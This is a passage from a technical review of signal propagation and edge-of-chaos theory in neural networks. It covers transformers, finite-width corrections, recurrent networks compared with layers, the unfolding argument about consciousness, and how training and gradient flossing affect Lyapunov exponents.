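This growth follows a power law with exponent $\zeta$, which never exceeds 1 in the transformers that Alekseev studies. Under the standard initialization of a common image classifier, $\zeta$ is about 0.67. At that value, the mean squared gradient in a 100-block network grows less than fivefold from the last block back to the tenth. If it grew by a constant factor of 1.12 per block, it would grow about 27,000-fold over the same distance.

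Bachlechner, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *ReZero is All You Need*, start with isometry even more simply, by multiplying $F$ by a trainable number that starts at zero. Each layer initially copies its input, so all singular values are exactly 1, whatever the activation function. In a test with 32-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR10, this version fitted the training data 7 to 15 times faster than the alternatives. Networks with residual connections but no normalization trained more slowly than networks without residual connections, which Bachlechner and colleagues attribute to a signal whose size changes with depth. They also trained fully connected networks of 10,000 layers, although only to fit the training set. In convolutional networks of ordinary depth, the benefit for accuracy was small and inconsistent. Validation error fell from 6.24% to 5.93% with 110 layers but rose from 6.27% to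 6.58% with 56.

### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, process a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. Attention layers, which replace each token's activity with a weighted average over the sequence, alternate with small feedforward networks that process each token separately. Signal propagation theory for transformers tracks the similarity between tokens in one sequence, whereas the earlier theory tracked the similarity between two inputs.

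Averaging makes tokens more alike. If attention is uniform, every token receives the same average, and the sequence loses its content. This is called rank collapse, and Noci and colleagues showed in 2022 that it makes gradients vanish. In *Geometric dynamics of signal propagation predict trainability of transformers* (2024), Cowsik and colleagues described a transition between an ordered phase, where tokens collapse onto a single direction, and a chaotic phase, where they stay apart. One exponent describes the angles between tokens, and another describes the gradients. Test loss after training was lowest when both exponents were close to zero.

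Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, object that both theories simplify attention too much to describe what happens when it becomes very selective. They treat each token's attention weights as the probabilities of states in the random energy model, a simple model of disordered materials that freezes into a few states at low temperature. In very long sequences, attention changes abruptly at a critical scale of the query and key weights. Below this scale, attention is nearly uniform and tokens collapse. Above it, each token attends to a few others chosen by the random weights, regardless of meaning. At twice the critical scale, each token effectively attends to about two tokens, however long the sequence, and training becomes unstable.

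The trainable networks occupy a whole region of settings below this transition, where the residual connections are strong enough for the network's depth. Giorlandino and Goldt trained a 60-layer language model from two settings in each regime, and the models that started in either form of collapse failed to learn, as predicted. Designers should therefore stay away from this sharp phase transition.

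Alekseev compared transformers with layer normalization to ones that replace it with a tanh-like curve, a recent proposal for simplifying the architecture. With the curve, the contribution to the growth factor falls only as $1/\sqrt{b}$, and gradients grow as the exponential of $\sqrt{b}$, slower than in a chaotic network but faster than any power law. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, these models failed to train beyond a depth that depended on the steepness of the curve. The normalized models trained at every depth tested, and those with 12 blocks also trained when the initial weights were up to four times larger. Each setting had only one run, lasting 10 to 20 passes through the data, so the results show where training is unstable but provide little evidence about final accuracy.

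Large language models, like the models in these studies, commonly normalize the input of each residual branch, so they probably don't need weights tuned to an edge of chaos. They need gradients that neither vanish nor explode exponentially, which the architecture provides over a wide range of weight scales. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies trained a large language model. "Critical" also implies less here than it did for tanh networks, because in Alekseev's theory tokens in a normalized transformer still become more alike with depth, even though the gradients grow only as a power law. When a tanh-like curve replaces normalization, the tokens stay distinct but the gradients become the problem.

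### Networks of finite width

The calculations for fully connected networks assume infinitely wide layers. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, works out the correction for layers of $N$ units. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by an average over its units. With finitely many units, this average fluctuates around $\chi_1$ by a relative amount of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. The logarithm of the distance therefore takes a random step in every layer, which makes it a random walk. Its mean step, the drift, is

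$$\mu = \ln \chi_1 + \frac{a_1}{N},$$

where $a_1$ is negative and depends on the activation function and the position along the critical line. For tanh at a bias variance of 0.05, $a_1 = -1.68$.

The sign follows from the way random factors multiply. Suppose each layer multiplies a squared distance by 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The average squared distance over many networks stays constant. But a typical network draws each factor about equally often, so its squared distance is multiplied by about $1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$ every two layers and falls to about 13% of its initial value after 100 layers. The average doesn't fall because a few networks draw mostly 1.2, and their squared distances grow large enough to offset the shrinkage in the rest.

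To keep the typical distance constant, $\chi_1$ must therefore be slightly above 1. At a bias variance of 0.05, the weight variance at the tanh boundary rises by about $8/N$. For $N = 64$ it rises from 1.76 to 1.88, and simulations give a slightly higher value of about 1.90. Gradients follow the same random walk because they pass through the transposed matrices. Over 96 layers of this width, backpropagation reduces the median squared gradient to 0.08 of its starting value at the infinite-width boundary, but only to 0.83 at the corrected boundary.

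The average squared gradient on the infinite-width line instead grew to 1.6 times its starting value. Typical and average networks therefore have different critical points, and the critical point for the average moves towards smaller weights. Caesar argues that this explains why a shift appeared in simulations of individual networks but not in earlier calculations, which averaged over networks. An engineer trains one network, and so should expect the typical behaviour.

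The size of the effect depends on the ratio of depth to width. For the same tanh setting, 100 layers of 4,096 units would reduce the typical squared gradient by only about 4%. Orthogonal weights make this reduction roughly four times smaller because they remove one source of the fluctuations.

For the training tests, Caesar chose a point on the line to suit the network's depth and gave the first layer smaller weights so that the signal starts at its steady size. Each table entry is the average MNIST accuracy of 100 networks after two passes through the data. The networks have 64 units per layer and no normalization or residual connections.

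| Initialization | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, weight variance 1, no biases | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| tanh, infinite-width edge of chaos | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| tanh, corrected edge of chaos | 95.2% | 90.3% |
| tanh, corrected edge, orthogonal weights | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| ReLU, He initialization | 91.0% | 49.1% |

The corrected line and the infinite-width line differ by less than the statistical error at both depths. In a larger comparison, with 1,000 32-layer networks on each line, the correction reduced the training steps needed to reach 85% accuracy by 4% and left the final accuracy unchanged. Most of the advantage over the standard rules came from the position on the line and the first layer. Orthogonal weights improved the deep networks much more than the correction did.

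A search on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, gives some independent support for the shift. For tanh without biases, the critical weight variance is 1 in the infinite-width theory and 1.31 in the corrected theory for this width. The best values in the search were 1.19 and 1.41. The grid was coarse, though, and in a separate scan with 32 units per layer, accuracy stayed flat up to about 1.5. The study is also a single-author preprint. Caesar states that a language model wrote the code and drafted the text under the author's direction, so an independent replication would be valuable.

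### After the first training step

Pennington and colleagues followed the singular values of orthogonal tanh networks during training and found that isometry persisted for some time. Networks that started with a slightly larger signal, and therefore a little more nonlinearity, preserved isometry longer, learned faster and generalized better than those that started closest to perfect isometry.

The networks of Bachlechner and colleagues start in perfect isometry because every layer merely copies its input, and they have to give up that isometry to compute anything else. A network's condition at initialization can therefore be a poor guide to its condition after training. "Initialized at criticality" describes a random network before its first update. Determining whether the same network is near the edge of chaos in use requires measuring its Jacobians again, with the trained weights and the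 inputs it receives.

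## Layers of a network compared with moments in time

Unrolling a recurrent network that updates in discrete steps makes its time steps correspond exactly to layers. Each step gets its own copy of all the units, and every connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$ runs from unit $j$ in one copy to unit $i$ in the next. Input that arrives at step 5 enters at copy 5. Over $T$ steps, this produces a feedforward network of $T$ layers with the same outputs as the recurrent network.

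An unrolled recurrent network with 1,000 units and 50 steps has one million independent weights because all its layers share the same weights, while an ordinary deep network of the same shape has about 50 million.

### Shared and independent weights

Mean-field theory needs the terms in a unit's summed input to be nearly independent, and weight sharing undermines this. After the first update, the activity depends on the weights, and the next update multiplies it by those same weights. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of RNNs* (Chen, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2018) therefore develops the theory for recurrent networks with fresh weights at every step, and uses simulations to see how much the sharing matters. *Unified field theoretical approach to deep and recurrent neuronal networks* (Segadlo, Epping and colleagues, 2021) derives the theory for both shared and fresh weights from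 a single calculation.

Let $C(s,t)$ be the average over units of $h_i$ at step $s$ times $h_i$ at step $t$, where a step can also be a layer. For an infinitely wide network that receives its input only at the start,

$$C(s,t) = M(s,t)\,\big[\sigma_w^2\,\langle \phi(h^{s-1})\,\phi(h^{t-1})\rangle + \sigma_b^2\big].$$

The two theories differ only in $M$, which is always 1 in a recurrent network but in a deep network is 1 when $s = t$ and 0 otherwise.

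When $s = t$, the equation depends only on the previous step, and $M$ is 1 in both networks. The size of the activity therefore changes in the same way in both, as does the correlation between the responses to two different inputs, even if new input arrives at every step. This is why both fields found the condition $\chi_1 = 1$. It also justifies the shortcut of redrawing a recurrent network's connections at every step, at least when the connections are Gaussian.

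| Quantity at infinite width | Shared and independent weights compared |
|---|---|
| Size of the activity at one step or layer | same |
| Correlation between two inputs at one step or layer | same |
| Growth factor and depth scale | same |
| Distribution of outputs read from one step or layer | same |
| Singular values of the end-to-end Jacobian | same in linear networks |
| Correlation between activity at different steps or layers | generally different |
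| Distribution of outputs read from several steps or layers | generally different |

Chen and colleagues give the result on singular values, citing a theorem from 2000. In a linear network, the Jacobian is one matrix multiplied by itself many times if the weights are shared, and a product of different matrices if they are independent. The distribution of singular values is the same in the limit, and they conclude that the conditions for dynamical isometry carry over to recurrent networks.

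Bayesian training averages over all weight settings in proportion to how well they fit the data, instead of choosing one. Segadlo and colleagues show that, because their outputs agree, infinitely wide recurrent and deep networks make identical predictions after this training if the readout uses only the last step or layer. The equivalence no longer holds when the readout uses several steps, as in many sequence tasks.

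Activity at different layers of a deep network is uncorrelated unless the layers share biases, whereas activity at different steps of a recurrent network is generally correlated. An exception is a discrete-time tanh network without biases that receives input only at the first step. Its activity at each step is uncorrelated with its activity one step earlier, whatever the gain. Its Lyapunov exponent passes through zero at the same gain as in the continuous-time model of Sompolinsky and colleagues, but the continuous-time model has an infinite correlation time at that point.

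At finite width, the architectures differ further. A chance deviation in a recurrent network's weights acts again at every step, so its effects can build up, while the deviations in a deep network's layers are independent and partly cancel. Accordingly, in simulations by Segadlo and colleagues, signal size varied more between random recurrent networks than between random deep ones. The effect was strong in recurrent ReLU networks with a weight variance of 1.73, which is below the stability limit of 2 in the infinite-width theory. Individual units hovered around non-zero values that the theory does not predict. The discrepancy shrank as the networks grew from 1,000 to 10,000 units.

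Chen and colleagues tested whether the theory still predicts training. They gave a recurrent network an image of a digit at the first step, then 10 to 1,000 steps of random input, and trained it to identify the digit. When the network used different weights at every step, the longest trainable sequence closely matched the predicted memory time. When the steps shared weights, the length deviated from the prediction, but the same settings were favourable. The theory of layers is therefore a good approximate guide to recurrent networks at initialization.

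If two copies of a recurrent network receive different inputs at every step, their states can never become identical, so the fixed point at perfect correlation disappears. Chen and colleagues conclude that signals travelling forward therefore have no critical point between order and chaos, and that memory time stays finite in a plain recurrent network. The condition for stable gradients is still $\chi_1 = 1$. A deep network that receives its input only once keeps the sharp boundary for both forward signals and gradients.

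### Where depth stops behaving like time

These results concern random networks over a fixed number of steps. A brain runs continuously, and several features of its dynamics have no obvious counterpart in a stack of layers. The analogy between layers and moments in time is strongest for residual networks. Their update rule, $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$, is the simplest numerical method for solving the differential equation $dx/dt = F(x,t)$ in steps of length 1. If $F$ changes only slightly from layer to layer and each step is small, the network approximates a continuous-time system. Independent random weights make $F$ jump between layers, so the approximation is poor at initialization, but training could in principle produce smoother layers.

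Even then, a Lyapunov exponent is a long-run limit, and depth is finite. In a network of 50 layers, any exponent between −0.02 and 0.02 changes a disturbance by less than a factor of $e$ from input to output. In practice, the edge of chaos is therefore a band of settings, which is wider in shallower networks. A recurrent network with an exponent of 0.02 can run for 1,000 steps, enough to multiply a small enough disturbance by nearly 500 million. The differential equation does not remove this difference, because if extra layers only make the steps smaller, the equation still covers the same interval. A random network can be extended indefinitely by drawing more layers from the same distribution, which is how the theory defines its exponents, but there is no such rule for adding a 51st layer to a trained network.

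Layers also have no activity between inputs. Each layer computes once per pass, and no activity carries over to the next input. In an image classifier, a disturbance to the activity during one picture has no effect on the next, whereas a cortex near a critical point would still be recovering from the disturbance when the second picture arrived. Treating the network as a differential equation doesn't change this, because time restarts at zero with every input. A language model that generates text does have a loop through time, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input.

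The third difference is that a deep network has no attractor, a set of states to which activity returns after a disturbance. When the ordered tanh network with a growth factor of 0.9 and a bias variance of 0.05 uses the same weights and biases at every step, it settles into a fixed pattern, and the correlation between its states at successive steps approaches 1. When each layer has independent weights, two inputs still converge on the same pattern within each layer, but that pattern changes from one layer to the next. The mean-field equations give a correlation between layers of only 0.14 if the layers share their biases, and zero if they don't. Only statistics of the activity, such as the size of the signal, settle down.

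Residual connections weaken this objection because they give all layers a common set of coordinates for comparing states. But different layers still apply different functions, and the process stops after the last one. If all the layers shared their weights and the network ran until its activity settled, it would be a recurrent network with an attractor.

Finally, neither a later layer nor a later moment can affect an earlier one, but a recurrent network has the same units at every moment, so a unit's output can travel round a loop and change what that unit does next. In a plain deep network, a unit's output reaches only units in later layers. The comparison with differential equations partly holds here, because each component of a residual network's running total persists from layer to layer and its earlier value influences its later one, although the units that compute $F$ still act only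 once.

Criticality over layers and criticality over time can therefore both have a growth factor of 1, a diverging scale for information loss, and slow, non-exponential convergence at the boundary. Only criticality over time can involve long-lasting correlations in ongoing activity or slow recovery of the same units after a disturbance. Toker and colleagues' claim concerns slow oscillations of the waking cortex, which are ongoing activity. The fact that an image classifier trains best when initialized at the edge of chaos is little evidence of whether it has the property they describe.

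### The unfolding argument

Time might not matter for consciousness, however, if a feedforward network could do everything that a conscious brain does. In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) use this possibility against what they call causal structure theories, which identify consciousness with a particular pattern of interaction among a system's parts. One such theory is integrated information theory, which equates consciousness with integrated information (Φ), a quantity that is zero in any feedforward system. Another is recurrent processing theory, which holds that visual processing becomes conscious when feedback from higher areas reaches neurons that the first sweep of signals has activated.

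The argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which it ultimately ties to what people report.
2. For every recurrent system, some feedforward system has the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems without measuring their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the relation between the two is what they want to discover.

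Doerig and colleagues conclude that causal structure theories are either false or beyond scientific test. They imagine a surgeon replacing a patient's auditory areas with a feedforward implant that turns the same incoming spikes into the same outgoing ones. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the patient still reports hearing rain. If the patient does hear it, the theory is wrong. If a proponent insists that the experience has gone, no report could confirm it. Stimulating the brain with electrodes does not help, because this is another input that the implant would have to handle correctly.

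The second premise rests on theorems that both kinds of network can approximate any input-output function to any accuracy. The feedforward version usually needs many more neurons, and how many more depends on the dynamics. If each step multiplies the trace of an earlier input by 0.9, and an unrolled copy may ignore traces below 0.1% of their initial strength, the copy needs about 66 layers. With a factor of 0.99 it needs about 690, and at the edge of chaos the number grows without limit. In the chaotic phase, the output can depend on the starting state however long ago the network started. But experiments have a finite length, and an hour in steps of 10 milliseconds requires 360,000 layers, which is impractical to build but possible in principle.

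Literally unrolling a recurrent network into a feedforward copy reduces Φ to zero but keeps every Jacobian, so a disturbance grows from layer to layer exactly as it grew from step to step. However, the theorems also allow a shallow, very wide copy with the same outputs. This copy has no long chain of Jacobians and must preserve only how the output responds to changes in the input. The dilemma for integrated information theory therefore also arises for a theory that ties consciousness to dynamics inside the network, but not for one on which criticality matters because of what it enables a brain to do, such as holding and combining information.

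Critics mostly attack the fourth premise. If measurements of brain activity can count as evidence, the internal workings of the two systems can be compared and the argument fails. Another objection is that the argument would also rule out theories based on the brain's algorithms, including the functionalist ones that Doerig and colleagues want to keep, because an enormous lookup table could reproduce a person's responses too. They reply that a theory such as global workspace theory, which holds that consciousness consists in making information available throughout the brain, survives because a feedforward network can also broadcast information. This reply works for unfolded networks but not for lookup tables, which don't broadcast information. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun (2020), in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"*, also call for a science of causal structure theories that goes beyond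 functionalism and behaviourism.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that causal structure theories imply that consciousness has no effect. If two systems behave identically and only one is conscious, consciousness makes no difference to what either reports. Nobody could then trust reports of experience, yet integrated information theory takes its axioms from experience. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) agrees that the theory's predictions cannot be tested directly, because the process it holds responsible for consciousness need not accompany any particular behaviour.

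Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same construction. He sees unfolding as a way to make a machine less likely to be conscious. He argues that theories of consciousness based on behaviour alone are unfalsifiable or trivial, since the same behaviour is used both to make the prediction and to test it. Internal organization must therefore matter, and a lookup table, which has almost none, is a very poor candidate for consciousness. A feedforward network with one hidden layer is already close to a lookup table, but an engineer would have to unfold a recurrent network to bring it that close.

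The unfolding argument does not refute theories about internal dynamics, because the objection about lookup tables is strong. It does show that an experiment would have to change a brain's dynamics while keeping its input-output function fixed to establish that closeness to chaos matters in itself. The subject's reports would then stay the same by construction. Experiments with anaesthetics cannot show whether closeness to chaos matters in itself or only through its effect on behaviour, because the drugs change both the dynamics and the behaviour.

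## What training does to a network's distance from chaos

Conscious brains have learned a great deal, so trained networks are a better match for them than random ones. The comparison with brains would be much stronger if training always brought networks near the edge of chaos. Some studies report that training moves networks toward the edge, but in others, networks learn by moving away from it or have to become chaotic to do their task.

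### Image classifiers

Ling Feng, Lin Zhang and Choy Heng Lai, the physicists behind *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, followed image classifiers through training. To create activity over time in these feedforward networks, the physicists gave a late layer as many units as an image has values, then fed its output back to the first layer as if it were a new image, over and over. They place the edge of chaos where

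$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\,\lVert J^*\rVert = 1.$$

Here $N$ is the number of values in an image, $J^*$ is the Jacobian of one pass through the network at the average state of the long-run activity, and $\lVert J^*\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J^*$. The square of the left side is the average factor by which one pass multiplies the squared length of a random disturbance, so it is the counterpart of the growth factor $\chi_1$ for a whole trained network instead of one random layer.

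A network with two hidden layers, trained on Fashion-MNIST, began in the ordered phase and became chaotic within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Its test loss, the error on images held back from training, was lowest after epoch 7, when the Jacobian norm was close to 1, near the edge of chaos. A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR10 also performed best near the edge, after epoch 5.

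For two much deeper architectures, ResNet and DenseNet, calculating the Jacobian required too much computation, so the physicists instead checked whether two almost identical images ended up apart after many passes. Both architectures started in the chaotic phase and moved towards the edge as their accuracy improved. The best networks were near the edge but did not always reach it. A very deep DenseNet stayed chaotic throughout training unless it was trained with both dropout and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update.

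In *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021) trained a network simple enough that they could calculate its phase from its weights. It had one hidden layer of $N = 784$ tanh units, matching the number of pixels in an image. When the weights average zero, the edge is where $N$ times their variance equals 1, the same condition as $g = 1$ in a random recurrent network. The network started in the ordered phase at $g = 0.5$. Training increased $g^2$ by a constant amount per epoch, and test loss was lowest around $g = 1$. Doubling the learning rate halved the time to reach the edge and hardly affected the lowest loss.

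Without weight decay, the network continued into the chaotic phase. With a weight decay of 0.00009, it stopped at the edge of chaos, and this setting gave the highest test accuracy. The experiment is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation because it deliberately changes the network's distance from chaos. But weight decay is also commonly used to reduce overfitting, the learning of accidental details of the training data, and that alone could explain the higher accuracy. The calculation also assumes that the weights are independent random numbers, which is no longer true after training.

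The definition is a problem for ReLU networks, which the first study used. Doubling the weights and biases of the last layer in the loop and halving the output weights applied to it leaves the classifier's answer to every image unchanged, but each pass around the loop now returns an image twice as bright. Enough rescaling would push an ordered network out of the ordered phase without changing its classifications. The position of the edge may still follow a real regularity of ordinary training, in which nobody rescales layers this way, but it is not a property of the classifier in use, which has no loop.

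### Recurrent networks that classify film reviews

In *Multiple Descents in Deep Learning as a Sequence of Order-Chaos Transitions*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a long short-term memory network (LSTM) to judge whether film reviews were positive. An LSTM's units have gates that control what an internal memory keeps. After each epoch, they ran the network on 500 reviews, one at a time. At the end of each review, they switched off the input, added a little noise to the activity of one copy of the network, and left another copy undisturbed. They let both run without input and compared them about 1,100 steps later. They also estimated the Lyapunov exponent over a finite time.

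Test loss was lowest at epoch 114, where the network first passed from order to chaos. In two further runs the best epochs were 190 and 120, again at the first transition. Wei and colleagues kept training to epoch 1,000, long after the network had begun to overfit. The loss repeatedly climbed as the network became more chaotic, then fell sharply within a single epoch as it returned to order. They counted eight of these cycles after epoch 500. One smaller drop, around epoch 650, did not appear in any of their long-run measures. Accuracy changed little during the cycles, so the swings in loss mostly reflect how confident the network was in its mistakes.

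In these runs, the best epoch coincides with the one at which the exponent reaches zero, as far as once-per-epoch measurements can show. But the exponent describes the network without input, whereas the network performs its task while receiving input. Since input can suppress chaos, the exponent with input may have been well below zero at that epoch. Training also does not always bring an LSTM to the transition. Small networks with a low learning rate stayed mostly in the ordered phase, and ten such runs showed no cycles. Ten runs with larger networks and a higher learning rate showed between 12 and 18 cycles each.

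Other work on the same task looks for indirect signs of a critical point. *Self-Organization Towards 1/f Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Chong and Feng, 2023) examined how the summed activity of trained LSTMs fluctuates from word to word. In many natural signals, the power at frequency $f$ falls as $f^{-\beta}$. White noise has $\beta = 0$, and a value near 1 defines 1/f noise, which some researchers regard as a sign of criticality. Published averages of $\beta$ for the human brain are about 1.3 for electrical recordings from the scalp and 0.84 for functional magnetic resonance imaging.

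An LSTM with eight cells had an average $\beta$ of 0.83, although its input was white noise. With 128 cells, the activity was also close to white noise, because many cells hardly responded to the text. Yet the large networks were 88.2% accurate, almost as accurate as the small ones at 89.0%. The similarity to brain recordings therefore depends on network size and contributes little to performance.

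Ren and Feng (2026), in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for avalanches in such networks. They counted a unit as active when its value differed from its own average by more than a threshold, and estimated how many units each active unit activates at the next word. A value of 1 would mean avalanche criticality. In eight-unit networks, the estimate rose during training to about 0.9 near the best epoch. Avalanche sizes in these networks roughly followed a power law, but its exponent changed with the threshold. Larger networks stayed further below 1, although most networks of every size reached an accuracy of about 87%.

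The estimate is based on how quickly the total activity's correlation with its past decays. The single linear unit described earlier, with feedback of 0.9 and random input, would also give an estimate of 0.9, even though it has no other units to activate. Ren and Feng's explanation of the 1/f noise further weakens the case for criticality. If the correlation decays exponentially at a different rate in each review, its average over reviews can decay as a power law even when no single review produces critical dynamics.

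The two LSTM studies also seem to disagree. Wei and colleagues' 60-unit network was at the transition to chaos at its best epoch, whereas Ren and Feng found that networks of about that size were below avalanche criticality at theirs. The training settings differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the two transitions occur at different places in trained networks.

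Ling Feng co-authored all five studies, which are the main evidence here that training leads to the edge of chaos. That evidence would be stronger if other groups had repeated the measurements, preferably with the driven exponent.

### Learning that suppresses chaos

Some learning methods start with a chaotic network and make it stable. In 2009 David Sussillo and Larry Abbott introduced FORCE learning, in which a recurrent network receives its own output as feedback. A fast learning rule keeps this output close to the target from the beginning, so the feedback suppresses chaos much as periodic input does in the experiments of Rajan and colleagues. After training, the network sustains the target pattern by itself. Sussillo and Abbott found that networks learned faster and more accurately if they were chaotic before training, provided the chaos was weak enough for the feedback to suppress.

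In 2013, Rodrigo Laje and Dean Buonomano recorded an irregular trajectory that a chaotic network produced spontaneously, then trained the recurrent connections until the network could reproduce it. When they disturbed the trained network, it returned to the learned trajectory, but its activity outside that trajectory remained chaotic. A single long-run exponent cannot describe such a network, because the exponent's value depends on which trajectory the network is following.

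Vaidya (2026), in *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, calculates when chaos disappears during learning. The model is the random network of Sompolinsky and colleagues with one added output, which returns to every unit through fixed random weights. A slow rule adjusts the output weights until the output matches a constant target. As the output grows, so does the feedback, which gives each unit a different and almost constant input. If $\hat y$ is the standard deviation of this input across units and $u$ the variance of the activity, chaos ends when

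$$g^2\,\langle \phi'(\sqrt{u}\,z)^2\rangle = 1, \qquad u = g^2\,\langle \phi(\sqrt{u}\,z)^2\rangle + \hat y^2,$$

where $\phi$ is tanh and $z$ is again a standard Gaussian variable. The first equation is the condition for local instability given earlier. Local instability and chaos end together here because the feedback barely changes over the time in which the units respond.

For a gain of 1.3, Vaidya finds that chaos ends at $\hat y = 0.2$. Solving the same equations for a gain of 1.5 gives about 0.43, so a more chaotic network needs stronger feedback. The learning rate affects when the network crosses the boundary, but not the feedback strength at which it crosses. Simulations agree with the predicted course of learning.

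The network's final distance from chaos depends on the target, and nothing in this process holds the network at the edge. If the target is large enough, the output keeps growing after the crossing and moves the network further into the ordered phase. If the target is too small to produce the critical feedback, then in the equations the network stays chaotic. The calculation covers only a constant target, and a network that must produce a complicated pattern may behave differently.

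### Why gradients need exponents near zero

Training by gradient descent favours the edge of chaos because error signals must not vanish when they are multiplied by all the Jacobians between an output and the earlier input it depends on. *Gradient Flossing* (Engelken, 2023) uses the fact that the Lyapunov exponents are the long-run per-step averages of the logarithms of this product's singular values. An exponent of −0.1 per step leaves 1.8% of the signal after 40 steps and 0.09% after 70, while an exponent of −0.01 leaves about half after 70. The exponents therefore need to be small in magnitude compared with one divided by the number of steps the task spans.

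One exponent near zero is not enough for most tasks. The ratio between the strongest and the $m$th strongest component of the error signal after $T$ steps is approximately

$$e^{(\lambda_1-\lambda_m)\,T}.$$

With exponents of −0.01 and −0.11, this ratio reaches about 22,000 after 100 steps. The error signal then carries information about practically only one direction of the activity, and the network cannot learn to store several things at once.

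Gradient flossing pushes the exponents towards zero directly. Engelken calculates the largest $k$ of them with the QR method described earlier, adds up their squares, and uses gradient descent to reduce the sum. The gradients of this sum remain usable because the QR method regularly resets the lengths of the vectors. The procedure can run before training on the task, during it, or both.

Engelken tested flossing on recurrent tanh networks of 80 units that started at $g = 1$. In one task, the network had to repeat a stream of random numbers after a delay. Ordinary networks learned this reliably only up to a delay of about 20 steps, while networks flossed before training reached 40. In a harder task, the network had to report whether two binary inputs from different earlier steps differed. Ordinary networks performed at chance once the older input was 40 steps back. At 70 steps, flossing before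 training no longer helped, but flossing again after 500 epochs of training raised accuracy above 80%. Longer delays required more Lyapunov exponents near zero.

Controlling the spectral radius of the weights or the size of single-step Jacobians did not bring the same improvement, which suggests that the relation between successive Jacobians matters. But flossing throughout training could make performance worse. Engelken suggests a trade-off between carrying error signals over long times and doing the nonlinear computation the task demands. Exponents near zero therefore help a network learn, but the finished computation may require different ones. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, so the size of the benefit elsewhere is uncertain.

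State-space layers, which some recent language models use in place of attention or alongside it, build slow forgetting into the architecture. Their recurrence is linear:

$$x_t = \Lambda x_{t-1} + B u_t,$$

where $x$ is the layer's state, $u$ its input, $B$ a matrix of input weights and $\Lambda$ usually a diagonal matrix. The Jacobian is $\Lambda$ at every step, so each Lyapunov exponent is the logarithm of the absolute value of one eigenvalue. In the linear recurrent unit, which Antonio Orvieto and colleagues introduced in 2023, a formula keeps these absolute values below 1 whatever training does, and designers start them close to 1 for tasks with long delays. An eigenvalue of size 0.999 has an exponent of −0.001 and retains 37% of a signal after 1,000 steps. The nonlinear operations sit between layers, outside the recurrent loop.

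Such a layer's exponents can stay extremely close to zero, but the layer has no chaotic phase, and its input cannot change the exponents. In Mamba, a later design, the input sets the rate of forgetting at each step, but the formula still rules out growth. These layers have the long memory of a network at the edge of chaos without being near a transition to chaos.

### Tasks that require chaos

A network must have a positive Lyapunov exponent to reproduce a chaotic system such as the Lorenz system by itself, so keeping the exponents at or below zero is a mistake for this task. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz, 2021) proves that gradients in common recurrent networks, including LSTMs, stay bounded if the activity settles into a stable fixed point or cycle, but almost always diverge if the activity is chaotic. Gates cannot remove this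 problem, because a network that cannot be chaotic has well-behaved gradients but cannot reproduce the system.

Their remedy is to change the training procedure. At regular intervals during training they reset the network's state to one that matches the data, which cuts the chain of Jacobians before the gradients grow too large. The exponent $\lambda_{\max}$ of the data suggests the interval:

$$\tau = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

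the time in which a small error doubles. With frequent resets the network never has to learn the slower parts of the motion, and with rare ones the gradients explode. For an LSTM trained on the Lorenz system, an interval of 30 steps worked well, while 5 was too short and 200 too long. The rule also worked for tanh networks and for temperature records from a weather station. Simply limiting the size of the gradients gave much poorer results.

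Reproducing a chaotic system is the clearest case of a task that determines how far from chaos a trained network should be. The network's Lyapunov exponent should match that of the data instead of being zero. Here too, the exponent depends on the input. A network that receives the system's true state at every step can predict the next state with a negative driven exponent, as a good reservoir does, but the same network has to become chaotic when it runs on its own predictions.

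Classification requires almost the opposite, because the network should discard differences between members of the same class. Matthew Farrell and colleagues reported in 2022 that trained recurrent networks compress their activity into as few dimensions as the task allows. For some tasks, the network must first expand its activity to separate inputs that a linear readout could not otherwise distinguish, and it compresses the activity at later time steps. Networks that were strongly chaotic before training were especially good at learning to expand and then compress. An exponent averaged over both stages could hide them.

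*KPFlow* (2025), citing early work by Sussillo and Barak, notes that many trained recurrent networks store their results in fixed points and other attractors. A network at a stable fixed point has only negative exponents. A network that stores a continuous quantity, such as a direction, may need a line or ring of fixed points. Disturbances along that line or ring neither grow nor shrink, so one exponent is zero while the rest can be strongly negative. This zero exponent comes from the kind of memory the task requires, and the network may still be far from chaos.

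### The edge of stability in optimization

The "edge of stability" that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues described in 2021 is different from the edge of chaos. It concerns the path of the weights during training by gradient descent. (Carroll's use of the phrase for reservoirs is unrelated.) Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and the loss $\tfrac12 a w^2$, where $a$ is the curvature of the loss. With learning rate $\eta$, each update multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta a$. The weight approaches its best value if $a$ is below $2/\eta$ and overshoots by more each time if $a$ is above it. At a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20, so a curvature of 19 multiplies the error by −0.9 per update and a curvature of 21 multiplies it by −1.1.

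A real network has one curvature for each direction in the space of its weights. Cohen and colleagues found that when each update uses all the training data, the largest curvature typically rises during training until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. The loss fluctuates from one update to the next but continues to fall over longer periods.

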